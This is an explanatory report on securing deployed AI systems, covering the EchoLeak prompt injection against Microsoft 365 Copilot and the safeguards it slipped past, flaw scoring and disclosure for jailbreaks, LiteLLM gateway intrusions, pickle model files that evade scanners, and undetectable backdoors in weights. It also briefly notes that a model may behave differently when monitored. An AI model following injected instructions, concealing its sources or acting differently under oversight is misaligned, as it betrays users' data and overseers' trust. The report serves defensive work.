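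The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or follow a link. The victim did have to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email. The attack then had to get past several safeguards:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Block hostile instructions in incoming text | The email read like a request to a human colleague |
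| Link filter | Remove outside links from answers | It missed some links |
| List of approved sites | Stop the browser from loading images from elsewhere | An approved Microsoft service could contact other sites |
| Source references | Show which documents an answer used | The email told Copilot not to mention it |

The problem underlying these failures was that Copilot put a stranger's email and the company's private files into the same prompt, and nothing reliably stopped instructions in the email from controlling what Copilot did with the files. Aim calls this an "LLM scope violation". It breaks the rule David C relays, that a model reading a stranger's text should have only the stranger's privileges.

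Microsoft could close this route without solving prompt injection in general, because the link filter and the list of approved sites were ordinary software that programmers could fix. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content.

### How long the repair took

Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025, found further problems in May and finished the repair that month. Aim waited until 11 June to publish. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss, who put the delay at five months and called it "on the (very) high side". The repair took about four of those months, and the fifth passed before publication. Gruss said Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain an unfamiliar kind of flaw to them.

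Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and Aim knew of none that had been affected. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded exploitation as "none" three days after publication. These statements did not come from three separate investigations. Aim could not see other companies' Copilot traffic, and CISA's entry probably means only that it knew of no attacks. Microsoft had the best records for finding a theft, but it did not say publicly what it had searched or how far back.

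### Why customers had nothing to install

Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could fix the flaw for everyone at once. Microsoft told users in its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), that they did not need to do anything and that it had issued the CVE for transparency. Cloud companies used to keep quiet about such flaws. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft promised to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers do not need to act.

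Customers could hardly check their own exposure to EchoLeak. With installed software, a firm compares its version number with those in the advisory. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, has only a dash in place of a version number. Customers could not tell when their service had become safe, and they could not rerun the attack because the vulnerable service no longer existed.

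Searching old records would have helped only a little. The stolen data could leave through a Microsoft service, so the theft might look like normal Copilot traffic in a company's network log. A firm that kept its logs for only 90 days could not have looked back to January, when the flaw already existed. The attacker's email would have been better evidence, provided the employee had not deleted it.

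Accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves beforehand. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk, which suggests that some others were safer. According to SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*, Microsoft offers labels that stop Copilot from processing outside emails. Using them makes Copilot less useful but could also limit the effects of undiscovered flaws.

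In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-26129, under the same title as EchoLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (Microsoft, 2026). An analyst who searches by title could easily confuse the two.

### Two severity scores for one flaw

On the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 (critical), while NIST scored it 7.5 (high) in the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scored it 3.9 for ease of attack, but Microsoft scored its impact at 4.7 and NIST at 3.6.

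The database's score is the sum of its two numbers, 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. Microsoft judged that the attack crossed from one security zone into another, which CVSS calls a change of scope. The formula then multiplies the sum by 1.08, so Microsoft's score is (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08 ≈ 9.3. Microsoft's score also counts possible tampering with some data, and the database's does not. With a change of scope but no tampering, the score would have been 8.6, so most of the gap comes from the disagreement about scope. CVSS assessors will face the same question with other assistants, because a model that reads outside email and private files together makes the boundary between zones unclear.

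Neither score shows whether a customer should act. A separate system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026 it put EchoLeak's probability at 7.2 per cent, higher than that of about 94 per cent of flaws, although Microsoft had repaired the service 18 months earlier. A firm that ranked flaws by EPSS alone would put this repaired one near the top of its list. Microsoft marks entries that need no customer action, so firms can filter them out.

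### Where firms learn of new flaws

Companies that offer AI products need a way for outsiders to report flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting channels at AI companies, security agencies and incident databases. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only three channels accepted anonymous reports. Most asked for the model's name but not its version or the product through which the reporter had used it, details that developers need to reproduce a flaw.

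AI has also made reports easier to write. At a July forum of the CVE Program (2026), software maintainers complained about duplicates, invented flaws and very long AI-written submissions. Speakers asked reporters for short descriptions with a working demonstration and, where possible, a proposed fix.

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws, but many exclude some model behaviour. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examines AI vendors' policies and finds that 91 per cent of the AI system flaws they mention were eligible. Model theft and data poisoning were eligible more than 80 per cent of the time, while vendors excluded some other model flaws relatively often. Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack in its programme for security flaws and sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues partly blame confusing reporting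 channels for the many jailbreaks people post on social media.

Deployers depend more on other people's publications. The public record describes EchoLeak in one sentence. That was enough for a Copilot customer, but the builder of a different assistant could learn almost nothing from it. Aim's account explained the mechanism, and Reddy and Gujral's paper added possible defences. A team that read only advisories would have concluded that it had nothing to do, even though its own assistant might have had the same flaw.

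Incident databases differ on what counts as an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that the AI Incident Database includes near harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. EchoLeak, which has no known victim, could fit the first definition but not the second. Coverage can also be thin. The AI Vulnerability Database listed only 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). These collections are more useful for planning tests than for urgent warnings.

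Firms also use catalogues of known attacks to check for whole categories they have overlooked. MITRE ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems, as ATT&CK does for ordinary networks. OWASP, a non-profit software security group, publishes a list of the ten main risks to language-model applications, and prompt injection came first in both the 2023 and 2025 editions. Real flaws can be hard to classify. Ravia put EchoLeak in three OWASP categories, while Reddy and Gujral put it in five. Ravia also considered "prompt injection" too broad a label to guide a defence. A detector for scope violations could look for something more specific, such as an outside email containing a request for internal company data.

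### How an analyst turns a report into a decision

Suppose the company in the earlier example, where Maya uses an email assistant, reads about EchoLeak in June 2025. The company doesn't use Copilot, so the advisory doesn't apply. But an analyst checks whether its own assistant, like Copilot, reads text from strangers, can reach private data, and produces output that can leave the company. The first two clearly apply. For the third, the company's policy software holds suspicious emails, but the analyst finds that the chat window loads images from any website, which gives data another way out.

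The analyst then tries to reproduce the flaw in a test account that contains only invented documents, one with a fake password. A company test server records whether the password arrives. It arrives in 14 of 200 attempts, or 7 per cent.

If an attacker sent the email to everyone and 300 employees each asked a question that retrieved it, about 21 of them would leak something. The assistant also handles contracts, and images load without anyone's approval. The analyst therefore treats the flaw as urgent, whatever score Microsoft's product received.

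The quickest repair is to stop the chat window from loading outside images, which works even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. Reddy and Gujral also suggest marking outside text and telling the model not to follow commands in it, but the model may ignore the marks. Excluding outside emails from any prompt that contains private files would be safer, but Maya could no longer ask for a summary combining a customer's email with the contract it mentions.

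To check the repair, the analyst repeats the 200 attempts, and the password never arrives. This shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the leak rate is below about 1.5 per cent, which could still mean four leaks among 300 employees. The analyst should therefore also test the rule directly, by confirming that the window blocks outside images however the model writes them. The tests should cover links and tools too, since Microsoft's first repair left problems that took another month to fix. Finally, the analyst checks that ordinary summaries still work and searches old logs for earlier leaks.

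A Copilot customer could confirm that it used the product and judge how sensitive its data was, but it had to rely on Microsoft to test the flaw, repair it and check the repair.

### Whether CVE suits weaknesses in models

EchoLeak's CVE covers Copilot rather than GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Copilot used. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends this practice. If a web application lets strangers query its database freely, the application is at fault, because the database is working as designed. Similarly, NVIDIA argues, a model that responds to a hostile prompt is behaving as models normally do, and the surrounding software should control who can query it and what happens to the output. A CVE for the model would only repeat that models are open to a known kind of attack. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model deliberately trained to misbehave when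 its input contains a hidden trigger, because the CVE would then identify a particular file that users should replace.

The CVE Program's AI working group takes a similar view. According to CVE Board minutes, the group believes most problems arise in applications. Zafran, a security company, reports that the group thinks a prompt injection can qualify for a CVE if it causes a familiar kind of harm, such as exposing personal data, as EchoLeak could have done.

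NVIDIA's argument is persuasive for flaws like EchoLeak but less so for jailbreaks. A deployer that rents a model may want to know that version 5.1 is vulnerable to a certain jailbreak and version 5.2 is not, even if the deployer can't repair either version. Without a shared name for the jailbreak, the deployer can't easily tell whether two suppliers are describing the same problem.

CVE would still be an awkward place to record a jailbreak. One jailbreak may work on models from five companies, so it's unclear whether it needs one identifier or five. It may work on 3 per cent of attempts in one product and 40 per cent in another, while a CVE record normally lists a version as affected or unaffected. There may also be no version that fixes the problem. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by NIST's Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails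 can stop every hostile prompt, though the proof does not show how hard the remaining prompts are to find.

The volume of CVEs is also a problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites a forecast of about 70,000 new CVEs in 2026, up from 48,000 in 2025. If every rewording of a jailbreak received an identifier, the list would grow much faster and become less useful.

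### A separate report for AI flaws, or a larger CVE

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) called for a standard AI flaw report, legal protection for honest researchers and a centre to pass reports to every affected company. FLARE-AI is a working version of the report, with six required fields and up to 30 in all. It accepts reports of harmful behaviour as well as security flaws. Early questions ask whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it, and the answers determine which questions follow. The reporter can then send one machine-readable file to several developers, agencies and databases.

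This would suit a jailbreak that works on many models, because its discoverer would no longer have to fill in a separate form for each company. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions on real flaws, but they have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. Sending a report to more people before a repair exists also makes a leak more likely.

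The case for extending CVE is that companies and governments already use it. According to Rootshell (2026), Palo Alto Networks has proposed adding AI-specific details to CVE records while keeping the existing network of organisations that assign identifiers. Security tools would have to support the new fields, but firms would not need to monitor another list. Longpre and colleagues designed their flaw reports to work with CVE, so the two approaches are compatible. A sensible division would give flaws like EchoLeak a CVE and use flaw reports for jailbreaks, linking the two records when a jailbreak exposes a flaw in an application.

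Some flaws will be hard to classify under any scheme. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* and gives developers advance notice of the vulnerabilities. The policy requires a security vulnerability to have a feasible technical fix, yet it includes universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any forbidden request. This is consistent only if blocking one known technique counts as a fix, even though the model remains open to others.

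### The Fable 5 report and sharing in 2026

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reportedly bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and got it to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the scramble that Amazon's report set off in the White House. On 12 June the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access worldwide.

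Anthropic announced Fable's return on 30 June, with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, a figure verified by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic also said that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the behaviour that had caused the alarm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is correct, the government restricted Fable for something that models still on sale could also do.

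Anthropic responded by drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with partners in its Glasswing security programme, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily others can find it. IT Brief New Zealand notes that the first criterion depends on the tools available at the time. A jailbreak that reveals a secret flaw would rate highly, but the same result would add nothing once ordinary scanners could find the flaw. Scores would therefore need dates, and firms would have to revise them as other models improve.

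Resilient Cyber points out that the scale doesn't account for what the jailbroken model is connected to. The same technique is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a shop's chatbot, so each deployer would have to adjust the score. The newsletter also objects to AI companies maintaining a scale that rates their own products. It would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, where the newsletter's author helped found a rival scoring project. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, proposed its own rating system, modelled on CVSS (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

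Cooperation with governments has grown since the Fable dispute. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic promised selected government partners more early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities, and planned a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for reports of cyber jailbreaks. CISA wants AI companies to play a larger role in the CVE Program.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share the flaw reports they receive with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect the competitors' systems. A firm that uses models from three suppliers should therefore not assume that a warning to one has reached the others, and should test all three itself.

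## Scanning the servers, gateways and files around a model

Copilot's customers had nothing to repair, because Microsoft ran the service. A firm that runs its own gateway or model server has to find and fix flaws itself before attackers find them. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes intrusions, investigated by Microsoft, into three AI systems. The most detailed case concerns LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway.

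### How intruders took over a LiteLLM gateway

LiteLLM, a gateway that passes a company's requests on to OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider, may hold the company's provider keys. Anyone who has those keys can use the models at the company's expense. LiteLLM may also hold the virtual keys it issues to teams and applications, the master key that controls the gateway, and the password for its database. Someone who breaks into the gateway can therefore get into several other systems.

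Microsoft is highly confident that the intruders came in through the gateway's exposed interface, and thinks they probably combined two known flaws. CVE-2026-42271 lets someone with a valid login run commands through a feature for testing tool connections. CVE-2026-48710 is in Starlette, a library for building web services, and can let a request bypass the login check. Together, the two flaws can let someone without a login run commands on the gateway.

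| What the intruders did | Sign in the server's records |
|---|---|
| Read the passwords and keys the gateway had received at start-up, and sent them out | A command reads the main process's start-up settings |
| Installed a program disguised as an ordinary system service | A program runs from a temporary folder |
| Removed rival miners and prepared the server to mine cryptocurrency | A command gains write access to low-level processor settings |
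| Used the stolen database password to copy model settings and virtual keys | A Python command refers to the database password and the gateway's tables |
| Added their own login key and made their files hard to delete | The list of authorised login keys changes |

The earliest useful sign was that the gateway process started a command shell and ran Python commands. A gateway passes requests along, so it rarely needs to do this. A single sign could still be an administrator at work, so Microsoft recommends looking for combinations, such as a gateway that starts a shell, reads passwords and then contacts an unfamiliar server.

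Microsoft published searches that its security customers can run for each of these signs. It says some of these searches produce few false alarms but gives no measured rate. It also doesn't say how many gateways the intruders entered or how long they had been inside before anyone noticed, so the case shows which signs to look for but not how early they would reveal an intrusion.

eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports other live attacks, including credential theft and cryptocurrency mining, which the security company Wiz recorded on decoy servers. Decoys provide good evidence that attackers are trying, but they can't show how many real companies have lost anything.

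### Why a patch does not end the intrusion

Installing the corrected version prevents intruders from getting in the same way again, but it does not remove their login key from the server. The stolen provider keys also keep working until someone cancels them.

If intruders steal keys from a server, it is safer to disconnect it, rebuild it from a clean copy and only then issue new keys. In another of Microsoft's cases, intruders altered RAGFlow, a system for searching documents with a language model, so that it copied every new provider key as a user entered it. A firm that replaced its stolen keys before cleaning that system would have given the intruders the new ones too. The firm should also check its providers' bills for usage it can't explain.

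Several of Microsoft's recommendations would limit the damage from the next attack. A firm can keep the gateway's management page off the internet, give each team its own virtual key with a spending limit, and keep provider keys in a dedicated secret store instead of the start-up settings. It can also restrict outgoing connections to approved addresses. The LiteLLM intruders tried three download tools in turn to send out what they had stolen, and this restriction would probably have stopped all three.

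### From a list of components to a rescan

A firm could have found this weakness before the intruders did, with a routine that is older than generative AI:

1. **List the components.** The list covers every model, library, server and key, with its version, location and owner. It has to include libraries inside other libraries, since a firm that listed LiteLLM but not Starlette would have missed half of the likely attack. Build tools can produce much of this list, known as a software bill of materials. Providers' billing pages can reveal keys that nobody wrote down.
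2. **Match the versions.** Software compares each version with new CVE records and with lists of flaws that attackers already use, such as CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list.
3. **Scan for open services.** The firm checks its own internet addresses from outside. This finds systems missing from the list, such as a test gateway that an engineer set up in March and forgot.
4. **Rank, patch and rescan.** The rescan should come from the same place as the first scan. It should also check the running program, because a server can keep running the old version until someone restarts it.

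Version matching cannot detect insecure settings. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234"* (2026) reports that Wiz found 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways, 294 of which accepted the example administrator key "sk-1234". Even a fully patched gateway that accepts this key is open to anyone who tries it. Version matching also does little about weaknesses in the model's learned behaviour, most of which have no CVE.

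Monitoring software also belongs on the list. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) describes a flaw in the NVIDIA program that reports the condition of graphics processors. Hundreds of exposed servers were vulnerable. Someone mining cryptocurrency on another company's processors would have good reason to crash this program, because it shows how busy the processors are.

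### Why the highest severity score may not come first

Suppose Maya's company finds four weaknesses on the same morning. The figures below are invented. The expected loss is the chance of an attack multiplied by the likely damage.

| Component | Weakness | Severity (CVSS) | Who can reach it | Chance of attack this month | Likely damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image library on an offline test machine | Known flaw | 9.8 | Two testers | 0.1% | $10,000 | $10 |
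| Gateway | Known flaw, already used by attackers | 8.8 | Anyone on the internet | 10% | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Document database | Known flaw, no known attacks | 7.5 | Staff | 1% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Model server | No password | None | Staff | 2% | $200,000 | $4,000 |

A team that worked in order of severity score would start with the image library, which is the least urgent of the four. The score describes the flaw in general and can't account for this company having installed the library on a machine that has no network connection and holds only test images. The team would also never get to the model server, because a missing password has no severity score.

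The probabilities are guesses, but they don't have to be very accurate for the ranking to be right. If the company had overestimated the gateway's expected loss by a factor of four and underestimated the database's by the same factor, the gateway would still rank first, at $50,000 against $40,000.

The time each repair takes can change the order lower down the list. Setting a password on the model server takes 15 minutes and upgrading the database takes two days, so it makes sense to set the password first even though the database is the larger risk. If the gateway's patch has to go through testing, the company can take the gateway off the public internet that morning. If this cuts the chance of attack to 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to $20,000 before anyone installs the patch.

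The ranking is valid only while the inventory is accurate. If a developer copies the image library into the live email assistant, where it opens attachments from strangers, the flaw rated 9.8 becomes urgent.

Estimates of damage should include neighbouring systems. Microsoft's third case involved Kestra, a program that runs automated workflows. Kestra had access to the software that manages the machine's containers (separate compartments for programs), and the intruders used that access to read settings, and potentially passwords, from other containers.

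### What counts of exposed servers measure

Security companies run the same kind of outside scan across the whole internet. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2 per cent, or about 735, required HTTP authentication.

The other 36,000 may not all be open to strangers. An HTTP gate is a web server's demand for credentials before it shows anything. Many applications instead show their own login page, or answer the first request and ask for a key later. A scan that looks only for the gate would count those as unprotected. Someone has to try to use them to learn how many are really open.

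Wiz did this with the example key and got into 9.6 per cent of the exposed gateways. That is far below 98 per cent, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Wiz tested one product and one key. Other gateways in its sample may have had different weaknesses.

The totals also depend on what the scanner looks for. Censys, which scans every public IPv4 address, counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up 63 per cent in nine months (Hinton, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*, 2026). LeakIX counted 12,269 servers running Ollama, a program for hosting one's own language models, without any authentication (*12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*, 2026). LeakIX's total is smaller but is better evidence of danger, because anyone could run the models on those servers. An earlier Cisco scan, which Tailscale describes, found about 1,100 exposed Ollama servers, but only about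 a fifth of them had a model ready to use.

Some of these machines don't belong to companies. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* found that large cloud companies hosted 32 per cent of exposed Ollama servers and that telecom and home networks hosted another 32 per cent. A scan can identify who owns the network but often not who runs the server, so the growth in Censys's count could include many hobbyists' servers.

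Censys says that exposure does not prove that a system is vulnerable. It found 113,926 exposed servers running n8n, an automation tool that stores the passwords of the systems it connects, and could read the version on 89 per cent of them. Of those, 76 per cent, or about 77,000 servers, ran a release with at least one critical flaw. This is stronger evidence of vulnerability than exposure alone, but a flaw may affect only a feature that the owner has switched off, or may require a login that the attacker doesn't have.

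eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a figure for companies instead of servers. Black Kite, which rates the security of other firms' suppliers, found critical unpatched flaws at 34.2 per cent of 18,160 AI companies, or about 6,200. A company-level figure can look alarming even when most servers are in good order. If each server had a 1 per cent chance of an unpatched critical flaw, independent of the others, a company with 42 servers would have a 34 per cent chance of at least one. A customer choosing a supplier would learn more from which system has the flaw and how long it has been there.

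These counts all come from companies, most of which sell security products, and not from academic or official surveys. CISA's list of exploited flaws is official, but it records which flaws attackers have used, not how many servers remain open to them. The best available check on the alarming totals also comes from a company. Google tracked more than 1,500 AI-related flaws disclosed in 2026, and *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google could confirm attackers had exploited only a handful. More than half of the tracked flaws, 782, were in software for coordinating agents. Google had not yet seen anyone attack AI infrastructure through a flaw still unknown to the software's maker, so for now patching promptly should prevent much of the harm.

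### How much time a firm has to patch

Defenders have less and less time to find and fix flaws. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws of all kinds, and which flaws they discover. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited about 18 flaws a month in the first eight months of 2026, up from 10.5 a month the year before.

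Most of that increase came from attacks on flaws that were already public. Attacks on zero-days, meaning flaws unknown to the software's maker, rose only from 8 to 11 a month, so by subtraction, attacks on disclosed flaws rose from about 2.5 to 7. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a patch, which shows them what the patch repaired and so how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. This is plausible, but Google has not measured it.

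Google's main example is a flaw that an AI research agent discovered in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were within seven. ThreatCluster's *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Exploitation* cites a Verizon report of a 43-day median repair time for exploited flaws. A firm that took 43 days to fix the BeyondTrust flaw would have been exposed to these attacks for 39 of them.

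Not every flaw is that urgent. Eighteen exploited flaws a month is about 0.2 per cent of August's disclosures. The number of flaws Google rated high-risk rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (Woollacott, 2026), but their share of all disclosures rose only from 2.6 to 3.3 per cent. A firm that tried to install every patch within four days would spend nearly all its effort on flaws that nobody attacks. It is better to rank flaws every day and immediately repair the few that are both exposed and dangerous.

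Ranking takes more work as the lists grow. Greig (2026), in a news story for The Record, reports a projection of 96,000 new CVEs for 2026, well above the 70,000 forecast mentioned earlier. CVE feeds can also lag behind attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* reports that attackers had used nearly 30 per cent of the flaws newly exploited in 2025 by the day the CVE appeared. Some vendors had already published warnings by then, so a firm should follow the advisories for its most important products as well as the general feed.

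### When the update itself is the attack

Installing every update immediately is also risky because a new release may be malicious, as one of LiteLLM's was in October 2026. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that in May the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file but did not revoke the key. Five months later, an attacker used the key to take control of LiteLLM's code and release a version that stole users' credentials.

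The poisoned version was available for about two hours. Wiz counted roughly 49,000 downloads, but the number of victims is probably lower because automated systems often download the same package many times. About four and a half hours after uploading it, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the credentials gave access to. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, found that the malware used a Python start-up hook, which is code that runs whenever Python starts, so a program could trigger it without using LiteLLM.

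Version matching could hardly have helped during those two hours, since the dangerous version was also the newest. A rule to wait a day before installing any release would have avoided that version, but for a flaw like BeyondTrust's, it would use up one of the four days. A firm can resolve most of this conflict by letting ordinary releases wait several days and installing urgent security fixes first on a test machine that holds no real keys, where staff watch for unexpected connections. Builds should also specify an exact version and its hash, so that they don't install a new release automatically.

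The key inventory matters here too, because the attacker could not have used the exposed key in October if LiteLLM had treated it as stolen and replaced it in May.

### Model files that run code when they load

A downloaded model can carry malicious code, much as a poisoned package can. Many older models are stored in pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call any function Python can import. An attacker can add an instruction that runs a system command. The command runs with the victim's permissions as soon as the victim loads the model.

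Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, runs an antivirus program on uploaded files and lists the functions that each pickle file would import. A function that builds a table of numbers is normal, but one that deletes files or opens a network connection warrants a warning. The site also shows results from outside companies' scanners.

Attackers have found ways past these checks. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models that the site's pickle scanner had not flagged. The models' makers had used an unusual form of compression and corrupted the files just after the malicious instructions. The scanner could not read the corrupted files properly, but Python carries out pickle instructions in order, so it ran the malicious ones before reaching the corrupted part.

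*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) identified 133 existing functions that an attacker could misuse but that scanners might not recognise as dangerous. Of these, 89 per cent got past even the best scanner tested. The paper also identified 22 ways in which common AI software loads pickle data, 19 of which the scanners missed entirely. A clean scan is therefore weak protection against someone who has studied the scanner. Because these attacks were designed to evade scanners, the 89 per cent figure is not an estimate of the share of malicious files in circulation that scanners miss.

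A list of forbidden functions will always have gaps, so another approach is to permit only the functions a model needs. Kellas, Christou and colleagues (2025) built PickleBall, a loader that uses the source code of the library that made the model to work out which functions to permit. It blocked every malicious model in their tests and loaded 79.8 per cent of the harmless ones. Rejecting the other fifth is a drawback, because an engineer whose model won't load may switch the protection off.

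Safer formats avoid most of the problem. Hugging Face's Safetensors format stores only the model's numbers and a short description of how to arrange them, and has no instruction for calling a function. The program that reads the file could still contain a bug, and a model's download page may also offer separate Python code that the user has to trust. Converting an old pickle file usually means loading it once, so a firm should do the conversion on an isolated machine. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9 per cent of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, so a firm that accepted only safer formats would have had to convert or forgo many of them.

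### Why a file scan cannot clear the weights

A file in a safe format can still contain a harmful model. Suppose someone trains a model to score CVs fairly, except that any CV containing the phrase "Blue Heron Sailing Club" gets 95 out of 100. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers. The file contains billions of numbers, just as it would without the backdoor, and no forbidden functions or suspicious instructions. Nobody has a list of correct values to check the numbers against.

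Testing the model's behaviour may not reveal the backdoor either, because a tester would have to guess the phrase. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of a model's inputs and outputs can detect. For certain simple kinds of model, even examining the weights doesn't reveal it. The proof concerns backdoors built with cryptography to avoid detection, and cruder ones may be easier to find.

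A hash can confirm that a firm has the same file its publisher released. This protects the firm if someone swapped the file after its release, but not if the publisher or someone who supplied the training data planted a backdoor.

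## What NIST and European law ask of firms after release

Firms decide how to do most of this scanning and monitoring. In the United States, NIST has studied what makes the work difficult but has not told firms what to do. European Union law requires some of it, although legislators have postponed many of the duties.

### What NIST heard from practitioners

Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One brought together 33 federal officials, another 26 invited outside experts, and a third 157 people. That makes 216, although the study's appendix gives a total of over 250. The study counts about 200 outside experts and more than ten federal agencies. Reviewers sorted the participants' statements, and excerpts from the 87 papers, into six categories of monitoring:

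| Category | Question | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Firms often lack correct answers to compare outputs with |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs lie scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | Mainly unhappy users answer pop-up surveys |
| Security | Can anyone attack or misuse it? | A model may behave differently when monitored |
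| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Many firms do not look for breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | Incident reports can miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

Other problems affected every category. Participants knew of no trusted standards for monitoring, and some were unsure what to measure. One reason, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), is that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models. Firms also have trouble sharing information. A model's developer may not know how people use it unless deployers share that information, which contracts or privacy law may prevent.

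Participants also said that thorough monitoring costs a lot, especially for agents' long tasks, and that firms have little incentive to report incidents. Even those willing to report did not always know how. One asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" Another asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?", which the study also leaves open.

A study like this shows which problems practitioners talk about, but not how common or serious they are. It can't show what share of firms have scattered logs, how many attacks those firms missed as a result, or whether a standard would have helped. Human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the papers, while security came up less often. Researchers may be neglecting human factors, as the study suggests, or the workshops may have attracted people who work on them. The literature search ended in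 June 2025, about three months before Anthropic noticed the GTG-1002 campaign.

The study sets no requirements for companies. A separate memo from the White House budget office requires American federal agencies to do continuous monitoring.

### Duties for high-risk systems in the EU

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A system that scores job applicants' CVs would normally count as high-risk.

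The Act uses the word "provider" more broadly than the industry does. A company that builds a recruiting system on a rented model and runs it under its own name is the provider of that system as well as its deployer. The firm that supplies the model is the provider of a general-purpose model, which has different duties. For the recruiting system, the Act requires the following:

1. **Keep logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26).** The system must record events automatically. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise.
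2. **Resist attacks (Article 15).** The provider must protect the system against people who try to change its behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned data, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidential information.
3. **Watch the system in use (Article 26).** The deployer must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it.
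4. **Learn from its use (Article 72).** The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in service, following a written plan.
5. **Report serious incidents (Article 73).** The provider must tell the national authority, investigate the cause and correct it.

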